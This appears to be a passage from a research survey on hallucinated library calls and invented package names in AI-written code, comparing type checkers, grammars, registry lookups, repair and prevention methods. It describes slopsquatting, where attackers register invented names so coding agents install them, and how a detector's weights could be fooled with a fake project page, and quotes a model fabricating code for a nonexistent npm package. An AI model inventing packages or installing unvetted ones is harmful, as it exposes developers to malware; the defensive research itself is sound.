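The type checkers Mypy and Pyright work out what kind of data each part of a program holds and report operations that do not fit. For libraries, they use stubs, files that list a library's functions with their parameters and results. The pandas stubs have an entry for `read_excel` but none for `read_exel`, so both tools report the second line. The stubs also list the result of `read_excel` as a DataFrame (the pandas table type), so a checker can catch a later call to `table.remove_nulls()` once the spelling is right. Khati and colleagues write that Mypy often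 misses functions that do not exist. This is most likely when it has no stubs for the library, since it has nothing to compare the name with.

A grammar is a set of rules for which sequences of text are allowed. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built theirs automatically from docstrings, the descriptions that programmers store inside a library's code. The grammar allows any text until the library's name or usual abbreviation appears, such as `pd.`, and then allows only documented names, so it rejects `pd.read_exel`. But it does not track what a variable holds, so it would miss `table.remove_nulls()`, which does not begin with `pd`.

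A lookup tool extracts the package names from a program and checks whether they exist on PyPI, Python's main package registry. The only package in this program is pandas, which exists, so the tool would not flag it. It would flag a program that imports `embedflow`, one of the invented packages that Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, could not find on PyPI.

### What type checkers and grammars caught

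Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested Mypy, Pyright and their grammar on programs written by the six models in the table below. The tasks came from three Python benchmarks that require libraries and include test cases. DS-1000 has 1,000 data science problems covering 7 libraries, Odex has 945 covering 79, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 covering 139. For comparison, they also asked the language model o3-mini whether each program would execute.

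They count a program as containing a library hallucination if it produces an attribute, import, type or module-not-found error. The table gives each tool's recall on library hallucinations, which is the percentage of these programs that the tool flags.

| Benchmark and detector | Claude-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemma2 2B | Granite 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, Pyright | 85 | 75 | 84 | 39 | 52 | 42 |
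| DS-1000, Mypy | 34 | 31 | 26 | 49 | 36 | 53 |
| DS-1000, grammar | 16 | 15 | 20 | 13 | 17 | 15 |
| DS-1000, o3-mini | 29 | 29 | 26 | 78 | 68 | 45 |
| Odex, Pyright | 26 | 64 | 71 | 31 | 36 | 30 |
| Odex, Mypy | 17 | 60 | 70 | 12 | 17 | 13 |
| Odex, grammar | 11 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 17 | 18 |
| Odex, o3-mini | 8 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 34 | 2 |
| BigCodeBench, Pyright | 24 | 14 | 24 | 44 | 36 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench, Mypy | 3 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 9 |
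| BigCodeBench, grammar | 6 | 11 | 6 | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| BigCodeBench, o3-mini | 15 | 14 | 14 | 47 | 50 | 15 |

According to the abstract, static analysis tools detect 14 to 85 per cent of library hallucinations and 16 to 70 per cent of all errors. Both ranges are for Pyright alone, and the second omits its best result, 82 per cent of all errors in GPT-4's Odex programs. Mypy and the grammar usually caught far less.

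Pyright had higher recall than o3-mini in 12 of the 18 comparisons and the same recall in one. o3-mini had higher recall in the other five, all of which involved the small open models. These comparisons are a fairly weak test of language models as judges, because o3-mini dates from early 2025 and the prompt did not mention hallucinations. The strongest judges on Delulu rejected more than 90 per cent of hallucinated completions, though on different code. o3-mini did poorly on invented imports, which were also hard for the Delulu judges. Mypy and the grammar did best on these errors.

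The tools also raised many false alarms. Pyright's precision on all errors ranged from 0.28 to 0.95, and was lowest on GPT-3.5's programs for BigCodeBench. About 22 per cent of those programs failed to execute, so flagging programs at random would give a precision of about 0.22. Mypy's precision was 0.22 and Pyright's was 0.28, so an alarm from either was weak evidence that a program would fail. The paper also reports a precision of 1 on library hallucinations in nearly every case, but this is less informative because it seems to follow from the calculation, which includes only programs that contain such a hallucination.

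### How much static analysis could catch

The recall figures also count a program as caught if the tool flagged it for an unrelated reason. To see how often this happened, Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined 600 failures with apparent library hallucinations, 200 from each benchmark. Claude-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Granite 3B had written the programs, and the sample included flagged and missed cases. For each failure, annotators decided whether the tool had found the actual fault and whether a better tool of the same kind could plausibly find it.

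| Benchmark | Method | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Within the method's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Mypy or Pyright | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| DS-1000 | Grammar | 11.2% | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| Odex | Mypy or Pyright | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Odex | Grammar | 6.5% | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| BigCodeBench | Mypy or Pyright | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| BigCodeBench | Grammar | 8.5% | 5.0% | 7.0% |

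The last column gives the paper's upper limit for static analysis, 48.5 to 77 per cent. Pyright's recall on Claude-3's programs is higher, at 85 per cent, and Miranda-Pena and colleagues attribute this to Pyright flagging programs for the wrong reason. The automatic figures for Odex are probably much too high. Pyright's recall on Odex averages 49 per cent over the four models in the sample, but the annotators counted only 19 per cent of the programs as flagged, and only 4 per cent for the right reason.

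The ceiling is an expert judgement about what tools could do, so it is less certain than the other columns. When two annotators labelled the same case, they agreed about 90 per cent of the time on whether a type checker could catch it. The Odex ceiling of 70.5 per cent may also be too high, because the causes that the researchers consider detectable make up only 49 per cent of the Odex sample. They attribute the high figure to the many Odex programs that return nothing, which a type checker can easily detect.

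Most of the room for improvement is in tracking data flow and control flow. Data flow is how values change as they move through a program. In pandas, `table["price"]` is usually a single column (a Series), while `table[["price", "cost"]]` is a smaller table (a DataFrame), and the two have different methods. If the program selects `table[columns]`, a checker has to work out what `columns` contains before it can tell whether the next method exists. Control flow is the order in which code runs. The checkers often failed to follow the program when it passed one function to another to run later, as with the pandas method `apply`. Flow problems accounted for 57.1 per cent of the sample from DS-1000, 42.4 per cent from Odex and 34.2 per cent from BigCodeBench.

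Incomplete type information causes other misses. The NumPy function `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list of options, but its stub does not specify this, so the checkers accept a list of pairs that makes the program fail. Gaps in docstrings can also cause false alarms. The grammar rejected `tf.int32`, a real data type in the TensorFlow library, because the docstrings did not list it. Better stubs would help with such cases, but some faults depend on data that no static tool has, so a checker cannot detect, for example, that a filter will leave a particular table empty.

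### Hallucinations that come from the benchmark

Some failures in the sample were due more to unclear tasks than to the model. The task did not specify the form of the input or output in 36.9 per cent of the cases from Odex and 34.1 per cent of those from BigCodeBench, compared with 1.1 per cent for DS-1000. For example, some BigCodeBench tasks mention a "dataset" without specifying its type. A model may reasonably write code for a pandas table when the test supplies a NumPy array. The array lacks the pandas methods, so Python raises an AttributeError and the benchmark records a library hallucination, even though every method in the program exists.

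In another 2.8 to 6.5 per cent of cases, the test code itself failed. Other tests accepted only one of several valid solutions, such as one of two ways to set a chart's title. This problem was most common in DS-1000, at 15.8 per cent.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues suggest that unclear tasks are related to short prompts. DS-1000's prompts average 872 characters and Odex's average 88. BigCodeBench's prompts average 663 characters but leave nearly as much unclear as Odex's, so length is at best part of the explanation.

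The researchers also removed the questions they had identified as faulty, between 3 and 7.7 per cent of each benchmark, and repeated the analysis. Recall on library hallucinations barely changed, and the ranking stayed almost the same. This supports the comparison between tools more than the absolute figures, because the researchers had looked for faults only in their sample, and the remaining questions probably contain similar faults.

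### Syntax trees and library introspection

Khati and colleagues built a narrower tool that looks for only a few kinds of fault. It turns the program into a syntax tree and reads the imports, abbreviations and function calls from it. It then imports each library and lists the functions in the installed version, a technique called introspection. In the example at the start of this section, it finds that `pd` stands for pandas and that pandas has no `read_exel`. Unlike separate stubs, this list cannot fall behind the library. However, importing a Python package runs its code, so introspection is unsafe for packages that nobody has vetted.

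The researchers tested the tool on 200 short Python programs that GPT-5 wrote for the test, using numpy, pandas, requests, matplotlib and json. Of these, 161 contained a hallucination and 39 did not. The tool flagged 141 of the hallucinated programs, a recall of 87.6 per cent, and none of the others. It caught 47 of 48 missing imports and 93 of 110 mistyped function names, but only one of three calls that did not suit their context, such as using `read_excel` to open a CSV file.

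The tool's 100 per cent precision is less reassuring because the test included only 39 sound programs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. At that rate, if 500 of 10,000 programs were hallucinated, as in the earlier calculation for Delulu, the tool would raise about 665 false alarms and catch 438 hallucinations. The recall is also hard to generalise, because the researchers chose faults that the tool targets. Nearly a third of the faulty programs, for example, have missing imports, which would count as code errors under Dasu and colleagues' definition because the library is real. Some of the misses look avoidable, such as `plt.plotx`, a function that does not exist in matplotlib.

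*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to Android programs written in Java. In the test, models replace outdated calls with current ones, which often requires several new objects and settings. The tool checks each name against the official Android specification. In a chain such as `f.g().h()`, it determines the type of `f`, checks that this type has a method `g`, looks up the type that `g` returns, and checks that type for `h`. It can therefore catch calls to a real method on the wrong kind of object.

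The researchers had Qwen2.5-32B and Codestral-22B each attempt 51 replacements and labelled the results by hand. They compared their tool with GPT-5-mini as a judge, counting the model's answer as correct only if its explanation was also right.

| Detector | Programs by | Hallucinated programs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination Inspector | Qwen2.5-32B | 26 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
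| Hallucination Inspector | Codestral-22B | 21 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-32B | 26 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | Codestral-22B | 21 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The judge's recall may be slightly too high, since its published counts imply only 24 and 18 hallucinated programs. Counting the omitted hallucinated programs as misses would lower recall to 0.62 and 0.48. The sample is small, but Tileria and colleagues' tool was clearly better than the judge at avoiding false alarms. The tool mainly missed calls that used a real method name with the wrong parameters, because it does not compare full parameter lists.

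Both syntax-tree tools had far higher precision than Pyright on BigCodeBench. One likely reason is that they report fewer kinds of faults, whereas a type checker also reports mismatches that may never cause a failure. The test sets also differ greatly, so these results don't show that the syntax-tree tools are better overall. Running the syntax-tree tools on the 600 failures from Miranda-Pena and colleagues' sample, along with some working programs, would be a fairer comparison.

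### Where a registry lookup fails

A registry lookup tests whether a package name exists, not whether the model used the right one. It can reject correct code when a package's import name differs from its install name, such as `cv2` for `opencv-python`. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found this problem in his own earlier results. He had published a list of package names that five models all appeared to invent, but 26 of the Python names on it came only from correct import statements.

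The opposite error occurs when the name belongs to an unrelated package. *Slopsquatting*, a blog post (Schipper, 2026), gives the example of a model that recommends installing `tabula` to extract tables from PDF files. A lookup would approve the name because PyPI has a `tabula` package, but that package formats text tables and had its last release in 2012. The PDF tool is `tabula-py`.

Schipper took this example from Raj and Sahu's paper of 24 August 2026, which reports that such names are common. Raj and Sahu gave 300 coding requests to Llama-3.1-8B and sent its failures to Llama-3.3-70B. Their detector first looks up each package on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier assesses its name and metadata, such as whether the PyPI page links to a GitHub project. The detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions, and half of those were names that existed on PyPI, which a lookup alone would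 have missed.

That half probably includes a lot of sound code. Of the 90 flagged mentions that existed on PyPI, 36 were of `pil` and 10 of `faiss`. Both are old PyPI packages, but `import PIL` and `import faiss` are also the correct ways to import the current packages Pillow and faiss-cpu. Including `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, at least 54 of the 90 flags concern names that are correct in an import statement but wrong in an install command. Raj and Sahu's detector has a list of such differences, but uses it only when PyPI has no package under the import name. They chose this rule so that the list would not exempt a package that an attacker had registered under an import name. They acknowledge that they did not check every flagged package by hand.

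A lookup can also miss an invented package name if someone registers it after the model makes it up. Attackers can do this in the hope that developers will install whatever the model recommends, which is called slopsquatting. Churilov collected invented names in April 2026 from DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and checked them against the live registries about six months later. By then, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, at least one of them with malware. He could still identify these as hallucinations by comparing each package's creation date with when the model had used the name.

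Other metadata might reveal such packages without a record of what the model wrote and when. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) combined a lookup with warning signs such as a recent first release and an empty author field. It tested this on 1,734 Python programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Codestral and CodeLlama. The warning signs flagged ten programs that the lookup had passed, but these involved only two packages. All six models had imported one of them because the prompt asked for it by name, and the paper does not claim that either is malicious. The ten flags are therefore not evidence that metadata can identify hallucinations.

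Attackers could also make their packages look more legitimate. In Raj and Sahu's classifier, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link carry 82 per cent of the weight. An attacker could easily supply the link by creating a fake project page, and Raj and Sahu did not test their detector against packages disguised this way.

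## Can a model repair hallucinated code?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 could repair hallucinated code, and it succeeded in 15.85 per cent of cases. They used HumanEval solutions they had labelled by hand and counted a repair only if the new program passed its tests. They left out CodeLlama-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B because they judged both models incapable of repair.

It is unclear what the 15.85 per cent is a share of. The paper describes it as a share of the hallucinations that GPT-3.5 had identified, but does not give their number. The figure also matches 26 of HumanEval's 164 problems. If it is a share of all 164, including problems with nothing to repair, GPT-3.5's success rate on actual hallucinations was higher.

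The test was also demanding. GPT-3.5 had to recognise the hallucination, name its type and correct the program in one reply. As the paper describes it, the prompt contained no error message or test result.

### Code that runs and code that is correct

Miranda-Pena and colleagues published a larger repair experiment in 2026. They used programs written by Claude-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Granite 3B that had stopped with an error: 1,383 from DS-1000, 1,171 from BigCodeBench and 825 from Odex. They gave o3-mini the code and the error and asked it to fix the problem. In some runs, o3-mini also worked with a type checker, Mypy or Pyright. They averaged the results over three runs.

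The table shows the results for o3-mini without a type checker, as percentages of all programs before and after repair. A program "runs" if it finishes without an error, and is "correct" if it also passes the benchmark's tests.

| Benchmark and measure | Claude-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Granite 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, runs | 73.1 → 82.3 | 73.2 → 82.8 | 76.8 → 85.3 | 33.6 → 56.3 |
| DS-1000, correct | 42.7 → 44.3 | 36.6 → 37.9 | 47.7 → 49.3 | 8.9 → 12.0 |
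| Odex, runs | 66.9 → 70.3 | 59.6 → 67.3 | 57.0 → 67.5 | 46.3 → 50.3 |
| Odex, correct | 42.2 → 43.6 | 35.8 → 40.4 | 35.2 → 43.2 | 18.0 → 19.6 |
| BigCodeBench, runs | 79.0 → 82.6 | 77.6 → 82.1 | 79.6 → 82.6 | 61.0 → 77.7 |
| BigCodeBench, correct | 45.5 → 47.3 | 39.3 → 41.3 | 46.0 → 47.2 | 20.6 → 26.7 |

Repair got many more programs to run than to pass their tests. On DS-1000, repair got another 8.5 of every 100 GPT-4 programs to run, but only 1.6 of those 8.5 passed. Across the four models, 14 to 19 per cent of the newly running programs passed on DS-1000, compared with 37 to 50 per cent on BigCodeBench and 40 to 76 per cent on Odex.

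The other newly running programs now give wrong results without crashing. The share of programs that did this rose in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On DS-1000, it rose from 29.1 to 36.0 per cent for GPT-4 and from 24.7 to 44.3 per cent for Granite 3B. This is a real drawback, because a developer will notice a crash but may miss a wrong number in a finished table. The true increase is probably smaller, since some of the benchmarks' tests reject valid solutions.

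The experiment also doesn't test the risk that automatic repair will break working code, because o3-mini received only programs that had failed. A tool that reviews everything a coding assistant writes would also receive working code, and could break it after a false alarm.

### Do hallucinations resist repair?

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also report what share of the errors remaining after repair are library hallucinations (imaginary features). On BigCodeBench, the share for Claude-3 hardly changes, from 30.1 to 29.8 per cent. This doesn't show that hallucinations resist repair, because the share can stay flat while the number of hallucinations falls.

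The paper does not state this denominator clearly, but its figures leave few possibilities. Before repair, 20.4 per cent of GPT-4's BigCodeBench programs failed to run, while the hallucination figure was 36.6 per cent. A program counts as hallucinated here only if it stops with one of four types of error, so 36.6 per cent cannot be a share of all programs. It also cannot be the share of the original hallucinations remaining, because that would be 100 per cent before any repair.

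If E is the percentage of programs that fail to run and s is the share of those failures that are hallucinations, the number of hallucinated programs per 100 is

$$H = E \times s$$

For Claude-3 on BigCodeBench, H was 21.0 × 0.301, or about 6.3, before repair and 17.4 × 0.298, or about 5.2, afterwards. Repair removed about 18 per cent of the hallucinations and about 17 per cent of the other errors. s stays the same when hallucinations and other errors decrease in the same proportion, and it falls when hallucinations decrease faster. The next table gives both measures, again for o3-mini without a type checker.

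| Benchmark and measure | Claude-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Granite 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000, share of errors (%) | 9.1 → 2.7 | 9.7 → 2.6 | 8.1 → 1.9 | 11.4 → 5.2 |
| DS-1000, per 100 programs | 2.4 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 0.4 | 1.9 → 0.3 | 7.6 → 2.3 |
| Odex, share of errors (%) | 20.4 → 16.6 | 15.8 → 15.8 | 13.7 → 16.0 | 24.0 → 23.0 |
| Odex, per 100 programs | 6.8 → 4.9 | 6.4 → 5.2 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 12.9 → 11.4 |
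| BigCodeBench, share of errors (%) | 30.1 → 29.8 | 35.7 → 34.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 | 40.0 → 39.0 |
| BigCodeBench, per 100 programs | 6.3 → 5.2 | 8.0 → 6.1 | 7.5 → 6.2 | 15.6 → 8.7 |

Repair reduced the number of hallucinations in all twelve cases. The only evidence that hallucinations are harder to repair than other errors comes from GPT-4's Odex programs. There, repair removed about 12 per cent of the hallucinations and 26 per cent of the other errors, so hallucinations made up a larger share of the errors that remained. On DS-1000, hallucinations were much easier to repair than other errors, and repair removed between 70 and 85 per cent of the hallucinations.

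The difference between the benchmarks probably comes more from the tasks than from o3-mini. Unclear input or output formats caused many of the apparent hallucinations on Odex and BigCodeBench, but almost none on DS-1000. When the format is unclear, a repair model may have to guess which one the test uses.

These products range from 1.9 to 15.6 per cent before repair, but the paper's abstract reports imaginary features in 8.1 to 40 per cent of responses. The abstract probably gives a share of errors as if it were a share of responses. Its two figures are the lowest and highest pre-repair shares in the table above, and the body of the paper describes the same range as a percentage of errors.

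The calculated numbers are still approximate, especially for Odex. The execution rates imply about 1,172 failing programs on BigCodeBench, almost exactly the number in the paper. On DS-1000 they imply about 1,433, compared with 1,383 in the paper. On Odex, if the rates cover the 550 questions that the researchers used, they imply about 936, compared with 825 in the paper.

Another limitation is that the researchers recorded only the first error in each program. Suppose a program imports a nonexistent module on line 1 and calls an invented method on line 9. If o3-mini fixes only the import, the program fails at line 9 and still counts as hallucinated, even though one of its two hallucinations is gone.

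### Why the type checkers did not help

Type checkers can show a repair model where to look, but they helped only slightly, and only in some cases on Odex. There, the execution rate for Claude-3's programs rose from 70.3 per cent to 71.1 per cent with Mypy and 71.3 per cent with Pyright. On DS-1000, 85.3 per cent of GPT-4's programs ran after o3-mini repaired them without a type checker, compared with 82.5 per cent with Mypy and 82.1 per cent with Pyright. On BigCodeBench, Claude-3's execution rate was 79.0 per cent both before and after repair with Mypy.

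Miranda-Pena and colleagues suggest that the quality of the benchmarks may explain the pattern. The quality of the checkers' reports may matter too. Mypy flagged only 5 to 9 per cent of the failing BigCodeBench programs, so it could rarely help with repair. A checker may also flag a harmless line, and o3-mini may then change the wrong part of the code.

A third possibility is that o3-mini received different error messages with and without the type checker. The paper doesn't specify whether "the error" in the prompt was Python's error message or the type checker's report. If o3-mini received Python's message when it worked alone and the checker's report otherwise, it had better information in the tool-free runs. The experiment would then compare feedback from execution with feedback from static analysis, and execution feedback produced better results on two of the three benchmarks.

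### Feedback from execution

Python's error messages are especially informative about library hallucinations. The message for `df.remove_nulls()` names the missing method and comes with a line number, so it identifies and locates the error before the model begins the repair. But a program that drops the wrong rows produces no error message, so only a test that checks the result will show the model the mistake.

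Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Yue Liu and co-authors, *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code*, in which ChatGPT revised its own programs after simple or detailed feedback. Simple feedback was a general statement that the code had quality problems, and detailed feedback added static analysis results and run-time error messages. ChatGPT managed to revise between 20 and 60 per cent of the code, with gradual improvement over repeated rounds. These results are dated, and they cover wrong output and poor maintainability as well as crashes, so they do not give a repair rate for hallucinations.

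Coding agents automate this loop. Gao and colleagues describe agents as systems that let a model plan, act and reason in steps while using external tools. An agent can run its program, read the error, look up the library's documentation and try again, without a developer copying messages into a prompt. This should make agents better at repairing library hallucinations than a model that gets one attempt. The advantage is smaller for code that the agent's tests don't run, and when the agent misunderstands the request and repeats the misunderstanding in its tests.

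Running code is a risky way to find invented packages. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) warns that a coding agent may pass a fabricated name to a package manager, which downloads and installs packages. If an attacker has registered that name, a tactic called slopsquatting, the installation succeeds and no error prompts the agent to repair the code. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* cites such attacks as one reason checks after generation can fail.

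### Correction without a model

A program can repair simple misspellings itself. A syntax-tree tool such as the one by Khati and colleagues has a list of the library's real functions, so a script can replace `read_exel` with the closest name, `read_excel`. Liu and colleagues suggest finding undefined variables by static analysis and replacing each one with the most similar variable that the program defines. In their example from CodeRL, this would turn `max_len_len_str` into `max_len_str`, but the program would still fail because it would then compare the length of a string with `None`, Python's placeholder for a missing value.

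This approach depends on the invented name being spelled like the correct one. It would not match `remove_nulls` to `dropna`, because the names are similar in meaning but not in spelling. A script that always picks the nearest name might insert a real method that does something else, and the program could then run but return a wrong result. A sensible tool would therefore replace a name only when the spelling is close and pass other cases to a model or a developer.

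### Blocking invented names during generation

Prevention avoids these problems if it works, because there is no faulty program to repair. One method is constrained decoding, which stops a model from choosing tokens that break a set of rules. Miranda-Pena and colleagues applied it to Granite 3B, using their docstring grammar as the rules.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability p(t) to every token t that could come next. Let a(t) be 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it does not. Constrained decoding replaces the model's probabilities with

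$$p'(t)=\frac{p(t)\,a(t)}{\sum_{u}p(u)\,a(u)}$$

Suppose the model has written `pd.read_ex` and gives the ending `el` a probability of 0.6 and `cel` 0.3. The grammar rules out `el` because pandas has no `read_exel` function. If `cel` is the only permitted ending, its probability rises to 1 and the model writes `read_excel`. If several endings are permitted, their probabilities relative to each other stay the same.

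Checking every possible token is slow, so the software first lets the model generate a token without restrictions and intervenes only if that token breaks the grammar. Even so, responses took an average of 34.76 seconds with the grammar and 22.3 seconds without it.

| Benchmark | Runs (%) | Correct (%) | Hallucinations, share of errors (%) | Hallucinations per 100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
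| DS-1000 | 33.6 → 36.3 | 8.9 → 6.5 | 11.4 → 8.0 | 7.6 → 5.1 |
| Odex | 46.3 → 45.9 | 18.0 → 18.6 | 24.0 → 23.0 | 12.9 → 12.4 |
| BigCodeBench | 58.1 → 54.2 | 16.0 → 12.7 | 44.1 → 46.6 | 18.5 → 21.3 |

The arrows run from unconstrained to constrained output, and the last column is again failures multiplied by the hallucination share. On DS-1000, the grammar prevented about a third of the hallucinations, but fewer programs were correct. On BigCodeBench, every measure got worse. Correctness fell by only two to three points on each benchmark, with about a thousand tasks in each, so chance may explain part of the drops, but there is no sign of a general benefit.

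Miranda-Pena and colleagues give two main reasons for the loss of correct programs. The docstrings that supply the grammar are incomplete, so the grammar sometimes excludes the right answer. The model may also be able to solve a problem in only one way, and when the grammar blocks that way, it has to continue with functions it can barely use. Tokenization is a further problem, because a model can split `pd.DataFrame` into tokens in several ways and the grammar may reject a valid one.

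One of the paper's examples illustrates the second reason. The task is to draw a stem plot (a chart of vertical lines with markers at their ends) and make it horizontal. Without the grammar, Granite 3B used the parameter `use_line_collection`, which the paper counts as imaginary. With the grammar, it used three real parameters that set the style of the lines and markers. None of them changes the orientation, so neither program does what the user asked.

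The increase in hallucinations on BigCodeBench may have a similar cause. The grammar can force the model to choose a real function but does not check whether the function suits the data. Passing the wrong kind of data often raises a TypeError, which the paper counts as an imaginary feature.

Package names are easier to check than function calls because a registry has a complete list of them. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names during decoding and aims to eliminate package hallucinations entirely. A complete list can guarantee that a package exists, but not that it is the right one, so `tabula` would still pass when the code needs `tabula-py`.

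### Retrieval and better prompts

Giving the model more information before it writes code is a way to prevent hallucinations without further training. In the later version of their paper, Liu and colleagues tried three such methods with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B. In the first, the model explained the task in its own words before writing any code. In the second, chain-of-thought prompting, it reasoned in steps. The third, retrieval, searched the project for code similar to the task and added it to the prompt.

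The researchers ran all the programs and then examined a random sample by hand. They tested retrieval on CoderEval, which consists of tasks from real projects.

| Method | Benchmark | Correct (%) | Hallucinated programs in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the task first | HumanEval | 61.59 → 54.27 | 30 → 16 of 115 |
| Chain-of-thought | HumanEval | 61.59 → 51.83 | 30 → 18 of 115 |
| Retrieval | CoderEval | 14.78 → 26.52 | 62 → 29 of 144 |

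The first two methods nearly halved the number of hallucinated programs, but the model solved fewer tasks with them. It produced 101 correct solutions without help and 89 after explaining the task, because 17 correct solutions became wrong and only 5 wrong ones became correct. With chain-of-thought, 22 became wrong and 6 became correct. Nearly all the solutions that became wrong had originally contained no hallucination.

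Liu and colleagues blame the model's size. A model with 1.3 billion parameters reasons poorly, so each extra step is another chance for a mistake that later steps build on. A larger model might benefit from the same prompts. The result still matters for judging prevention, because researchers who counted only hallucinations would have considered both methods successful.

Even when a prompt helped, it did not always remove the hallucination. One task was to add up the absolute values of the numbers in a list and multiply the sum by the product of their signs. The original program took the absolute value of a product instead of multiplying the signs. After explaining the task, the model wrote a new program that treated every sign as 1 or −1. The sign of zero is 0, so the program was right except for lists that contain a zero.

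Retrieval reduced conflicts with the request from 38 to 17 and knowledge hallucinations from 21 to 9. In one case, the model had used `self.my_dict`, which did not exist in that project, instead of the correct attribute, `self.__order`. The retrieved code included a method from another class with much the same logic. This suggests that some of the gain may come from having a near-solution to copy, which a developer working on something new would not have.

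The results for packages are less encouraging. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* tested two methods on crates, the packages of the programming language Rust. With retrieval, the model receives the five crates from a database that are most relevant to the task. With self-refinement, the model reviews its finished answer and revises it if it finds a problem. The table shows the reported hallucination rates in per cent.

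| Method | DeepSeek | OpenCoder | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.92 | 19.28 | 20.07 |
| Retrieval | 20.00 | 18.32 | 20.41 |
| Self-refinement | 18.66 | 17.06 | 17.76 |

Self-refinement removed between 11 and 15 per cent of the hallucinations. Retrieval removed at most 9 per cent, and Qwen2.5 did slightly worse with it. Self-refinement can work only if the model recognises the crates it has invented, a dependence that *PackMonitor* criticises. Retrieval did better in earlier work that *PackMonitor* cites, lowering DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's package hallucination rate by about a quarter, from 16.14 to 12.24 per cent.

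Retrieval may have worked best on CoderEval because the model had no other way to learn the names in those projects. Gao and colleagues note that models are more likely to hallucinate about private code, which is not in their training data. A model already remembers many names of public packages, and a list of five suggestions does not stop it from using them. If the program needs a sixth package, the model still has to rely on memory.

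Another approach is to retrieve documentation after a first draft, when it is clearer which functions the program needs. De-Hallucinator (Eghbali and Pradel, 2024) queries the model repeatedly and adds references to relevant library functions each time. According to a summary by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, retrieval reduced hallucinations by 3 per cent, and repeated queries improved exact matches with the correct imports by 15 per cent. Eghbali and Pradel did not confirm that the resulting code ran.

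### Changing the model itself

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on selected examples, has reduced package hallucinations much more. *PackMonitor* cites a hallucination rate as low as 2.66 per cent for some models after training on data that excluded hallucinated package names. The paper argues that attackers can exploit even this rate, because they need only one invented name that developers install.

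Gao and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning gives a model examples of what to write but no explicit signal about what to avoid, so it can make a wrong token more likely if that token appears often in the data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards some answers and penalises others, can discourage specific outputs. For package names, the penalty could come from a registry lookup instead of from people, because the lookup shows whether a name exists.

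*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* proposes changing the model locally, using a small set of examples, instead of retraining it. Local changes are attractive because full fine-tuning can alter behaviour unrelated to packages. Any such method needs to be tested on ordinary programming ability as well as hallucination rate, since a model could avoid inventing packages by recommending only the few best-known ones, even when a task needs a more specialised one.

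## When the request names something that does not exist

Repair and prevention work only when the user has asked for something possible. But a user may ask for a package that nobody has published, perhaps because another model recommended it, or for an algorithm that contradicts a mathematical proof. No code can satisfy such a request, so the model should say so and, if possible, suggest an alternative. Ordinary coding benchmarks don't test this, because every task in them has a solution.

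Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests by hand to test it, in Python, C++, Rust, Go, Java and JavaScript. Each has a one-sentence memo that explains the problem with it. The requests fall into three families:

- Theoretical impossibilities (118 requests) conflict with a proof, contradict themselves or name an invented algorithm. One asks for an exact count of the distinct values in a stream of data, using a fixed amount of memory.
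- Plausible nonexistent entities (about 106) are packages, header files, compiler options or language features that do not exist. One request names `serde_ultra`, an invented Rust package that resembles the real `serde`.
- Typos, transplants and open tasks (about 46) include misspelled package names, JavaScript libraries requested in Python, and textbook problems with a changed condition.

The researchers also wrote 91 solvable controls, each a minimal edit of one of these requests. A control might replace the invented package with a real one that does the same job. A model that refuses everything would do well on the 270 requests and fail all the controls.

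Claude Opus 4.6 judged every reply, using the request and the memo. One of the researchers labelled 138 replies, and the judge agreed with 94 per cent of the labels. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researcher labelled the replies blind but then re-examined every disagreement with the judge. Most of the remaining disagreements were about controls where a model had used a real package but invented part of its interface. The judge apparently called these hallucinations and the researcher called them correct, although the paper's definition supports the judge.

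### Five replies to one request

In one request, a user on a deadline wants to load environment variables (settings such as passwords that a program reads when it starts) with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`. No such package exists. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, replied with an install command and this line:

```javascript
require('dotenv-vault-lite').config();
```

It added a set of options, a TypeScript version and a sensible tip about keeping the settings file out of version control. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated on this request. The table applies the paper's definitions to possible replies.

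| Reply | Label |
|---|---|
| States that the package does not exist and suggests a real one | Refusal |
| Gives code for the package without any warning | Hallucination (confident fabrication) |
| Warns that the package may not exist, then gives code for it | Hallucination (hedged compliance) |
| Uses the real package `dotenv` without mentioning the change | Hallucination (task substitution) |
| Reaches its length limit without giving an answer | Hallucination (degenerate output) |

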